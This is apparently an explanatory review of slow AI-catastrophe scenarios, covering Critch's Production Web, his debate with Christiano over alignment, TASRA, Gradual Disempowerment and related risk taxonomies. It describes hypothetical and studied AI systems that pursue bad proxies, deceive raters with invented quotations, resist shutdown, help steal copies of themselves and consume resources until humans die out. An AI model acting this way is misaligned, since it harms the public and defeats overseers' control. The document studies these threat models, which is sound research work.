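The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

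The most automated companies negotiate faster and begin to trade heavily with one another. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

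Each company is roughly trying to maximize production in its industry. Its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned early on to produce good business results. People can buy plenty of goods very cheaply. Regulators can't work out how the companies make so much, because the companies have replaced banks with digital currencies and left no paper trail. Courts are little help because antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity.

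People eventually agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

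Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. A much faster version begins with software organizations that broker deals in a digital currency, and they are covering the Earth with factories by the second year.

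Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still ends up in the same place. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend alone.

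In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. This pressure rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including production by humans. It works as a control loop, a feedback mechanism that returns events to the same course, so aligning or shutting down one company's AI may change little. Critch considered Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk a similar idea, but thought they had paid little attention to the control loops that keep such processes going.

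Critch did not think this replaced an explanation in terms of agents. One can say that many agents destroyed humanity together, or that competition gradually took control away from humans and then drove them extinct. The first description suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction. The second suggests reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He thought both kinds of intervention were valuable and "arguably necessary".

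Critch's post applies the same reasoning to accidents. In his example, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The war is an accident because a more reliable system would have helped, but a relationship that did not rest on mutual threats would also have helped. Critch concluded that the two labels can apply to the same event.

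### How the Production Web differs from Part I

| Feature | Part I | Production Web |
|---|---|---|
| What the systems pursue | Many measurable proxies, such as profit, complaints and reported crime | Mainly production within an industry |
| Where they operate | Companies, investment, police and lawmaking | A network of automated companies |
| Why people hand over control | The systems deliver measurable results, and states that slow down fall behind | Companies that do not automate fall behind |
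| Why the harm is hard to see | The figures look good and the whole becomes too complex to understand | Goods are cheap and audits reveal little |
| Why people cannot reverse it | Society depends on the systems, which work against reform | Society depends on the companies, whose facilities are well defended |
| How it ends | Human values become one force among many | Humans go extinct |

The stories also rely on competition in different ways. In Part I, a police force could hide crimes even if no other institution used AI, because the problem is how people score its work. Competition spreads the practice and puts anyone who stops at a serious disadvantage. In the Production Web, one automated company would still need human suppliers and customers. The danger comes when enough companies can supply each other that their production no longer depends on anything people provide.

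### Whether aligning each system with its operator would be enough

Critch and Christiano both tested their explanations by asking whether the catastrophe would still happen if every AI system did what its own operator wanted. They called this single-single alignment because it involves one system and one person or organization.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had already commented that the management assistants seemed misaligned with their own users. Critch asked for one decision in the story that showed this, so that he could explain how a highly aligned system might have made it. Christiano also thought the story strongly suggested misalignment, but he found it too vague about individual decisions to say which were misaligned. He instead questioned how aligned systems could produce the outcome.

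Christiano agreed that competition would make companies, including aligned ones, automate, trade and invest as efficiently as they could. But competition does not determine how the proceeds are used, and an aligned company would use them as its shareholders wished. In the story, machines still secure electricity and materials for new factories while people run out of food and oxygen. He expected aligned machines to put the same effort into securing what people needed. An aligned chief executive would also explain the danger to the board and ask for help avoiding it.

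Critch thought competition would favour companies that had no plans for their resources except to acquire more. Christiano replied that this advantage was very small. He estimated that if one investor saves 95 per cent of their income and everyone else saves 99 per cent, the investor's share of the world would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only 31 per cent, because it is multiplied by 10,000 to the power of (0.95/0.99 − 1), which is about 0.69. People could afford to stay safe at their present quality of life, because this would cost a tiny fraction of so large an economy.

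One commenter questioned Christiano's starting point, noting that companies today maximize their share price, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a competitor the shareholder has also invested in. This complicates the test, because "what the operator wants" could mean the company's official target or its shareholders' interests. If it means the target, the share price is another proxy, and the Production Web looks much like Part I.

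### Critch's aligned chief executive

Critch answered with a more detailed example. An automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. Competitors move faster, so the board tells it to act without checking in. The executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board does the same while wishing the others would stop. They fail to negotiate a general slowdown, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

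The example depends on treating alignment as a matter of degree. Critch objected to calling a system "aligned" when it is only very close to perfect, because small errors compound. For instance, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He thought companies would deploy a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe for a world full of such systems.

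Christiano was willing to speak of degrees of alignment, but he thought this chief executive was badly misaligned. He called a system that keeps its owner satisfied with each decision while drifting from what the owner wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He said the same of a system that takes someone's property and will not return it, or behaves well only when someone can check, knowing that its actions will lead to that person's death. He saw preventing such behavior as the purpose of alignment research.

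The two descriptions fit different stages of the story. At first, the board understands the risk and chooses speed, so a system that warns the board and then obeys is aligned by Christiano's 2018 definition, because it is trying to do what its operator wants. Later the company stops benefiting its shareholders at all, and it is hard to see how it could still be aligned with them. Critch's argument therefore depends on the early, voluntary concessions leading to a point from which the boards can't recover, while Christiano's depends on an aligned system remaining responsive throughout, even when nobody has time to supervise it.

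A commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how hard it was to correct the system in the meetings. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and the boards had given up an easy correction for the sake of speed. If it took a large share of the effort spent training the system, the boards had never really had an aligned system.

The invented city shows why the choice of operator matters. The officials want less crime, but their system chooses policy B, which frightens victims out of reporting. A system aligned with the officials would have chosen A. But suppose the city competes with its neighbours for investors, who look only at reported crime. The mayor might then knowingly order B, fearing that investors would leave if the city published honest figures while its rivals did not. A system that carried out the order would be aligned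 with the mayor but would harm the residents. The mayors of the competing cities could avoid this by agreeing to publish honest figures, but Critch thought people would fail to reach that kind of bargain.

### Why the bargain might fail

To explain how this could happen even if most people cared about human values, Critch imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve those values. Within the first, a subculture develops that puts efficient business ahead of everything else. Its fully automated companies make the first culture richer and more powerful, so the second allows a similar subculture to grow. Each step is too small to make the cultures' leaders unite to stop the process. The technology remains aligned with the people in the subcultures, but those people have stopped caring about humanity's survival and eventually lose control too.

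Christiano asked why people who valued only power would win against people who cared about human flourishing but still invested for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy or invest in the power-seekers. He also cited Wei Dai's argument that groups with shared values may coordinate better than groups with mixed values. Production is a simple goal for automated departments in different countries to share, whereas their human owners disagree about much else.

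Christiano tested this with an example of widget makers in the United States and China. He saw no reason for an American company to give its methods to a Chinese one, since it would lose to a company that charged for them. Critch replied that fast, automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both would benefit. But companies whose owners care about human welfare could make the same deal. This part of Critch's argument needs an example of cooperation that only the production-maximizers could achieve, and he did not give a convincing one.

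Carl Shulman thought governments would intervene before the stories ended in human extinction. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, and China's exceeded $14 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about the danger would warn leaders that they too would die. Only a handful of governments would need to agree, and they could accept a large economic cost while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman admitted that this might change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers.

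Critch replied that there was at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would each keep giving up control of their technology until humanity went extinct. He put the chance of a single agent taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Shulman agreed that software from several countries could rebel together, and that competition might lead people to deploy it too early, but he still expected good one-to-one alignment to remove most of the risk. Critch's 10 per cent doesn't settle the dispute, because it combines futures with and without well-aligned AI.

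Another commenter offered a case meant to pass the test. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are trying to help them but are bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend threats that trigger automatically, which lead to a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would give irreversible control to systems that couldn't forecast such a disaster. The commenter answered that leaders might wrongly assume that a system better than humans at many tasks was also good at this one. This is a stronger counterexample than the Production Web because it needs only one serious error of judgment, rather than years in which aligned systems fail to stop their owners from losing everything. Its systems are also less competent than the advisers Shulman described, so it shows that alignment without competence may not be enough.

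### What the two men agreed on

Christiano had understood the post to imply that cooperation itself was the problem. Critch said he did not believe this, and that his closest view was "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem". He thought solving it required people to be good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they seemed to broadly agree.

Rohin Shah commented that the Production Web and Christiano's second slow story each depended on a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. He thought the stories would no longer be very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed, which concedes that much better alignment could prevent his story even if the competitive process remained. This is consistent with his original post, which had listed both kinds of intervention.

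In another exchange with Critch, Christiano wrote that AI progress creates or worsens many existential risks besides failures of intent alignment, but that intent alignment would be enough to avoid the Production Web. He had given Dai a similar answer in 2019.

Critch and Christiano continued to disagree about what researchers should work on. Critch expected companies to fund alignment because they want their products to obey them, so he thought a new researcher could do more good by studying how AI-enhanced companies and countries might bargain with and govern each other. Christiano pointed out that in the Production Web scenario, trillion-dollar companies are already trying and failing to make their systems do what they want. Kosoy added that people with aligned AI could ask it to design better methods of cooperation. Shah also slightly favoured alignment research, but thought a researcher's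 own interests mattered more.

Another commenter thought the two positions differed in practice, because Critch seemed to believe that good institutions, constant oversight and weaker competition could keep imperfectly aligned systems safe, while Christiano preferred to fix the misalignment. The commenter took Christiano's second slow story as a counterexample to Critch's approach, since people in it try constant oversight, which works for a little while and then fails catastrophically. The story gives a reason to doubt the strategy, though it can't show how often the strategy would fail.

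### TASRA sorts risks by who is responsible

Critch retold the Production Web story two years later in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of AI risks he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted to widen a debate that had mostly concerned one misaligned system. Their taxonomy asks whose actions led to a harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Each answer leads either to a type of risk or to another question, so every large-scale harm from AI is assigned a type.

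| Type | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable for the technology | The Production Web |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect a major effect on society | Artificial hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks online |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust each other |
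| 4. Willful indifference | The creators expected harm as a side effect and allowed it | A company keeps a profitable system that harms its users |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Creators outside government intend harm | AI built for terrorism |
| 6. State weaponization | A state intends harm | AI deployed in war |

The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real case of the first type. Trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell feared that they might not be able to do so with more powerful systems.

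In their version of the Production Web, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status instead of maximizing production. The companies' software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question about why an aligned company would care about production for its own sake, because the software now copies goals that people already had. However, the objectives are still "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence", so misalignment still helps to cause the disaster. The ending is also less certain. People might shut the companies down and endure decades of hardship, fight them, or die before organizing a defence.

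Critch and Russell propose mostly institutional remedies. They suggest regulating algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs, and creating bodies to monitor the whole "algorithmic economy", including whether people can still shut it down. They also call for technical methods that let many people delegate to many AI systems. Otherwise these systems could fall into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

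Critch and Russell place the Production Web in Type 1, but we have to use their questions to infer where Christiano's stories belong. Part I as a whole also seems to be Type 1, because companies, governments and police forces all contribute and nobody is mainly accountable. But its separate failures could belong to other types. One Type 3 example is a mediation service that governments use to negotiate treaties. Its developers train it to keep users engaged, as a proxy for doing the job well. It settles small disputes while making the treaties so complicated that governments can't manage without it, and international trade slowly declines. This closely resembles Part I on a smaller scale. If the developers had expected this harm and continued for profit, it would be Type 4.

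By the same reasoning, Part II is Type 1 when many developers across the economy build the influence-seeking systems. Part II would be Type 3 if one laboratory built them all and expected no substantial risk, and Type 4 if that laboratory knew the danger and went ahead. The two stories can therefore fall into the same type. The taxonomy is based on what the creators expected and intended, so it does not separate policy B, which suppresses reports to improve a score, from policy C, which does so to keep its position. If the same city officials commissioned both policies and expected no harm, both would be Type 3.

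Misalignment can therefore occur within several of the types. Critch and Russell discuss it mainly under Type 3, where a system trained on user feedback might deceive its user, create problems that only it can solve, or try to avoid being switched off. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concerns ways that everyone might die, criticizes TASRA for classifying intended and unintended harm without considering whether humans help cause a catastrophe, or how many do. TASRA's first question is whether the technology's creators form a unified group, but a catastrophe that many people help cause and one that machines carry out alone can both be Type 1.

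## Gradual disempowerment (2025) describes a slow loss of control that need not involve scheming AI

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether the slow story could happen if every AI system did what its operator wanted. Four years later, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system schemed against them. The Production Web became dangerous once its companies could do without people, and the paper applies the same idea to culture and government as well as the economy.

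### Why institutions might stop serving people

"Gradual disempowerment" begins with the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though not automatically. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems depend on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

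In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they earn money by doing so, and the customer can pay for it mainly because he or she also does useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both, and then money would no longer go mainly to workers.

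Several pressures push companies to rely on AI instead of people. A company that supervises its AI closely may lose to one that lets it decide. Developers can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Companies that employ people must also comply with minimum wages and safety standards that don't apply to AI. And if people expect machines to take over a job, fewer will train for it, which makes automation more necessary.

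The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well on investments or state payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that direct the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so those that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to die out. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create, spread and consume culture among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models.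 Even models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and taxes on AI profits could make other governments less responsive too. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. An automated force would remove that check and could detect unrest before it grew into a serious protest.

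One might hope that each of these systems would correct the others. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- Influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both public policy and cultural attitudes.
- A repair to one system can put more strain on another. If the state distributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.
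- The same incentives to replace people operate in all three systems at once.

Companies that profit from automation can therefore use their wealth to win over politicians and the public, which lets them automate further.

### What the argument says about misalignment

Kulveit and colleagues call a system, whether societal or AI, aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. Their main sections are headed "Misaligned Economy", "Misaligned Culture" and "Misaligned States". Gradual disempowerment is therefore a form of misalignment by their definition, but the misaligned systems are institutions. Christiano's definition would not cover this, because it concerns what an AI system is trying to do.

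"Gradual disempowerment" argues that the process does not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, coordinated power-seeking or deliberate scheming by AI systems. It can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". That condition is compatible with bad proxies, since policy B in the invented city also did exactly what its score rewarded.

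Another passage contains a stronger claim, that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient" to stop gradual disempowerment. The claim also appears in the conference summary of *Position*, the version published in July 2025. On this view, solving the alignment problem Christiano worked on would leave gradual disempowerment partly unsolved. Some AI systems in the scenario could still be misaligned, and misaligned AI could still do harm.

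Kulveit was more specific in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long critical response to the paper. He said the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment do not need misaligned AI if "aligned" means a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He accepted that they do need misaligned AI if "aligned" means something as demanding as carrying out what humanity would want on full reflection.

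*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Christiano's 2019 essay twice. It first cites the essay to support the claim that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. It later credits him with arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, and quotes a summary of both stories. That argument fits Part I better than Part II, because the quoted lines about influence-seeking patterns end in "sudden breakdowns". Kulveit and colleagues do not say what kind of risk either story is. They identify the Production Web, as Critch and Russell describe it, as the earlier scenario that matches their own. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

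### Whether the systems must pursue bad proxies

In both Part I and gradual disempowerment, many AI systems spread through society because institutions that hold back from using them fall behind. The usual figures look healthy, people no longer understand the systems they rely on, and there may be no clear moment when people lose control. The two accounts differ mainly in why institutions stop serving people.

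| | Part I | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI systems pursue | Measurable proxies for what people want | Whatever the institutions using them reward, which may or may not be a bad proxy |
| Why institutions stop serving people | The proxies no longer track what people want | The institutions no longer need people |
| What prevents reform | Competition, complexity and systems that work against reform | Competition, complexity and people's loss of bargaining power |
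| What better training objectives would do | Remove the original fault | Remove one aggravating factor |

Kulveit and colleagues say that bad proxies can make matters worse, but their central argument doesn't depend on this. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did. In the published version, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this as AI amplifying "existing misalignments with human preferences".

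Suppose the invented city counts crimes correctly, and its system chooses policy A, which intimidates nobody. The officials want safe streets partly because residents pay the city's taxes and serve in its police force. Later, data centres pay most of the taxes and machines do the policing. The officials tell the system to guard the data centres first, and it does. Crime rises in the residential districts. The residents can still vote, but they have little other leverage because the city no longer needs much from them. No proxy has failed, and the system has been aligned with the officials throughout.

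Part I cannot happen this way, because it requires systems that pursue the wrong thing. The new story is also more clearly structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since different officials would face the same pressures. But the officials in this example still get what they want, so to show that everyone loses power, Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain how the people at the top lose it.

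### Whether aligned assistants would prevent it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* focuses on that gap. It agrees that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners. If they earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments can tax the wages at more than half. Most people might lose their influence this way while a small group kept theirs, which is a concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity.

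The critic then asks how that small group could lose control. A few countries and companies will probably lead in AI, with perhaps dozens of people in charge. If developers have solved alignment, these people can ask truthful, superhuman assistants where events are heading, and the assistants will warn them if they are about to lose everything. The leaders are few enough to negotiate, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they can use AI to find and keep agreements. Shulman had given Critch much the same answer in 2021. The critic guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

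Kulveit replied that the objection relies too much on formal ownership and office. Property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so an economy in which people live on investments depends heavily on the state. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king now has little say over how much it collects or how the government spends it. Leaders of large institutions often serve the institution more than they control it, and Kulveit expected institutions to align their AI with their own interests. If government AI served the American state as a whole, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer controlled. If it served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

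He also denied that people with money would necessarily control culture, since culture shapes what they want to buy. He claimed, for example, that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate on American social media, although the people behind them have almost no economic power.

The critic asked why leaders would not notice that government AI was sidelining them and change its goals. The critic also argued that an AI truly aligned with the state should pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting citizens. Another commenter thought the example of the king weakened Kulveit's argument. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers with those precedents in mind. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. That is closer to the usual story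 of AI takeover than to a gradual loss of influence.

The same commenter accepted that persuasion played some part, since aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire who argued against their privileges. But witty writers were scarcer then than capable AI would be. Even if groups favouring humans paid for only 1 per cent of AI-generated content, that content might be almost as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

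A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf gave a more ordinary example of good advice not helping. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even if an AI adviser recommended it. The commenter suggested this was largely an unintended result of consumer protection laws and of rules that discourage companies from listing their shares. An assistant can explain such an obstacle, but removing it takes political action. The example shows how ordinary people could miss out on the gains from AI. It is a weaker answer to the objection about leaders, because they can change the law.

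The critic also tried to make the best case for the other side. In it, developers know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political allies, governments want systems that justify their competitive behaviour, and companies don't want products that criticize them. Eventually even the companies' own staff have no truthful assistant to consult, so they get no warning. The few people who still have one can't persuade the rest, who take its warnings as attacks.

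The critic found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and company staff would have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves. The case again involves a bad proxy, since the assistants withhold hard truths because the market responds to what customers like in the short term, not to what is good for them. Such assistants would count as misaligned by Christiano's definition. The main difference from Part I is that these companies could build something better and choose not to.

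Kulveit and colleagues also recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Both sides therefore think good assistants would help, but they disagree about whether institutions would adopt them in time and whether their advice would change what institutions do. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* was more optimistic about technical work, arguing that "corrigibility" would solve the problem. The word broadly refers to AI that accepts human correction, but the commenter did not mean it in Christiano's sense.

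The critic considered one version distinctive and worth some attention. In it, AI systems do not seek power but remain somewhat misaligned, and competition makes people use them anyway. The critic compared this to Christiano's "going out with a whimper", though perhaps with somewhat better-aligned AI. Like Shulman in 2019, the critic thought this middle stage might not last, because people could have millions of AI systems work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human.

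Another commenter asked Kulveit whether the systems in Part I and in Christiano's 2021 story were substantially less aligned than his standard required. On Christiano's account they are, because they get their results in ways their developers would reject. Gradual disempowerment therefore adds most to Part I in cases where AI systems do serve the people in charge, though it is also hardest to see how those people would lose power in such cases.

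Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out organized resistance and conflict. What people believe AI is doing to them will affect how they respond, just as customers who believe a bank is failing can make it fail. Fear of disempowerment could therefore produce political movements that slow, redirect or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation, but they expect both to weaken as states and companies need people less. Jedlička's argument is strongest for the early years of the process, when workers can still strike and soldiers can refuse orders.

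### Decisive and accumulative risk

Jedlička makes the same criticism of an earlier account of slow catastrophe, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes risks by how the catastrophe unfolds. A decisive risk is that superintelligent AI causes abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can be irreversible.

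Her example is set in 2040, after years in which manipulation, digital insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have weakened society. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Some of the earlier harm is misuse by criminals and terrorists, while other parts of the story involve faulty systems or economic pressures. An accumulative catastrophe can therefore have causes from every category that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

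Kasirzadeh does not discuss Christiano's essay, but her definitions can be applied to it.

| Story | How it unfolds | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One superintelligence suddenly takes over | Decisive |
| Part I | People gradually lose the ability to steer society | Accumulative, but with no triggering event |
| Part II | Influence-seeking systems spread for years, then a war, disaster or cyberattack sets off a collapse | Accumulative, with an abrupt ending |
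| Gradual disempowerment | People gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and state | Accumulative, but with no triggering event required |

Part II fits the accumulative definition better than Part I does, because it has both a long build-up and a trigger. Although it includes a "bang", it differs from Kasirzadeh's decisive pathway because it involves many systems rather than beginning with a single misaligned superintelligence. In her later analysis, she distinguishes the two types by their source as well as by how they unfold, and traces accumulative risk to the effects of many AI systems. Part II belongs with the slow stories on that basis too, although everyone agrees that it describes misalignment.

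The distinction is more useful for deciding how to watch for danger. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole financial system. The scenario in Part II would need both, because the danger builds up across the economy but the influence-seeking systems come from training.

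*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a similar build-up, in which harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and falling wages interact and do more damage together than separately. Bales assumes that no AI agent has the unlimited ambitions that would lead it to conquer the world. This assumption excludes the most ambitious influence-seekers in Part II, but a slow catastrophe remains possible.

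*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk in one category, "gradual loss of control", which it classifies as unintentional and involving many agents. In its example, AI displaces workers until they can no longer afford to survive. Part I would also fit the category's broad description, but the definition, like Kasirzadeh's, includes a critical event that triggers the catastrophe, and neither Part I nor gradual disempowerment requires one.

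## Risk taxonomies of 2025 and 2026 that include structural or systemic risk

AI developers and governments need risk taxonomies that cover criminal use, faulty products and unemployment as well as gradual or sudden catastrophe. Three prominent taxonomies appeared in 2025, and one had a second edition in February 2026. Their definitions are general, so placing Christiano's two stories in them takes some inference. The placement matters because the remedies, and who is expected to act, differ by category.

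### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the concept of structural risk in 2019, co-wrote it. The paper groups risks that call for similar remedies, so its categories depend mainly on which actor, if any, has bad intent.

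| Area | Definition, in brief | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the AI system did not foresee | The real world is complex |
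| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

By this definition, a system that pursues a bad proxy is misaligned only if it knows that its developer did not intend the harm. Suppose the system that chose policy B in the invented city understood that the officials who commissioned it wanted less crime, but recommended frightening victims anyway because that would lower the number of reports. The system would be misaligned even if it hid nothing.

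Suppose the system has learned only that police visits lead to fewer reports, and not what the number is for. Then it does not know, in the ordinary sense, that anyone would object. But this is not clearly a mistake either, because a mistake comes from a short sequence of outputs and the intimidation goes on for years.

Shah and colleagues narrow this gap in a footnote that gives "know" a very broad meaning. They include a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, and one that training has led to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and a harmful action is good. A police system that intimidates people because of a learned habit would probably count too. It is less clear whether a system with no grasp of what people want would count, but the sophisticated systems in Part I do have that grasp.

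The definition also refers to the developer's intent, whereas Christiano's refers to the operator's. The two intents can differ when a city buys its system from an AI company. If the mayor knowingly orders policy B and the company forbids such uses, the harm is misuse. If the company does not object, the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment, though it may be structural if competition with other cities pushed the mayor into it. The same harm can therefore fall under different areas, depending on what the system knew and what the company intended.

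Both of Christiano's stories are best read as mixtures of misalignment and structural risk. Part I as a whole meets the definition of structural risk because correcting one city's system would not change any other institution's system. Part II also meets it, because aligning one influence-seeking system among thousands would not stop the others from spreading or prevent the final collapse. Shah and colleagues allow for such overlaps and say that their four areas are "not a categorization". Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, which is both misalignment and misuse. For mixed cases, they recommend the remedies for each area involved.

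That placement is an inference, since the four definitions do not mention slow failure through bad proxies. The closest explicit statement is about "multi-multi alignment", the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people or organizations at once. Other researchers have treated this problem as part of alignment, but Shah and colleagues count most harms from it as structural. They would probably call the Production Web structural if each company's AI served its owners, and at least partly misalignment if it did not. Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether the AIs in the Production Web serve their owners.

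### Active and passive loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*

The *International AI Safety Report* began because governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park wanted a shared scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task. The 2025 and 2026 editions both divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place loss of control under malfunctions, but they treat the slower form of loss of control differently.

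*International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by 96 experts that Bengio chaired, described loss of control as AI systems coming "to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to supervise properly, or trust the systems so much that they stop supervising them. Competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

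The passive form closely resembles Part I, except that it does not require a bad proxy. Bengio discusses bad proxies in the same section as "goal misspecification", which is close to outer misalignment. In one experiment, people had limited time to rate an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write more convincing but less accurate summaries, often with invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

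Bengio treats goal misspecification as a cause of misalignment and discusses it while explaining active loss of control. The 2025 edition therefore contains both halves of Part I, the faulty objective and the gradual surrender of decisions, but does not combine them into one story. The later stage of Part I, when the systems work against reform, would count as active loss of control. Part II is also mainly active, although society first makes itself dependent on automation in a way that looks passive.

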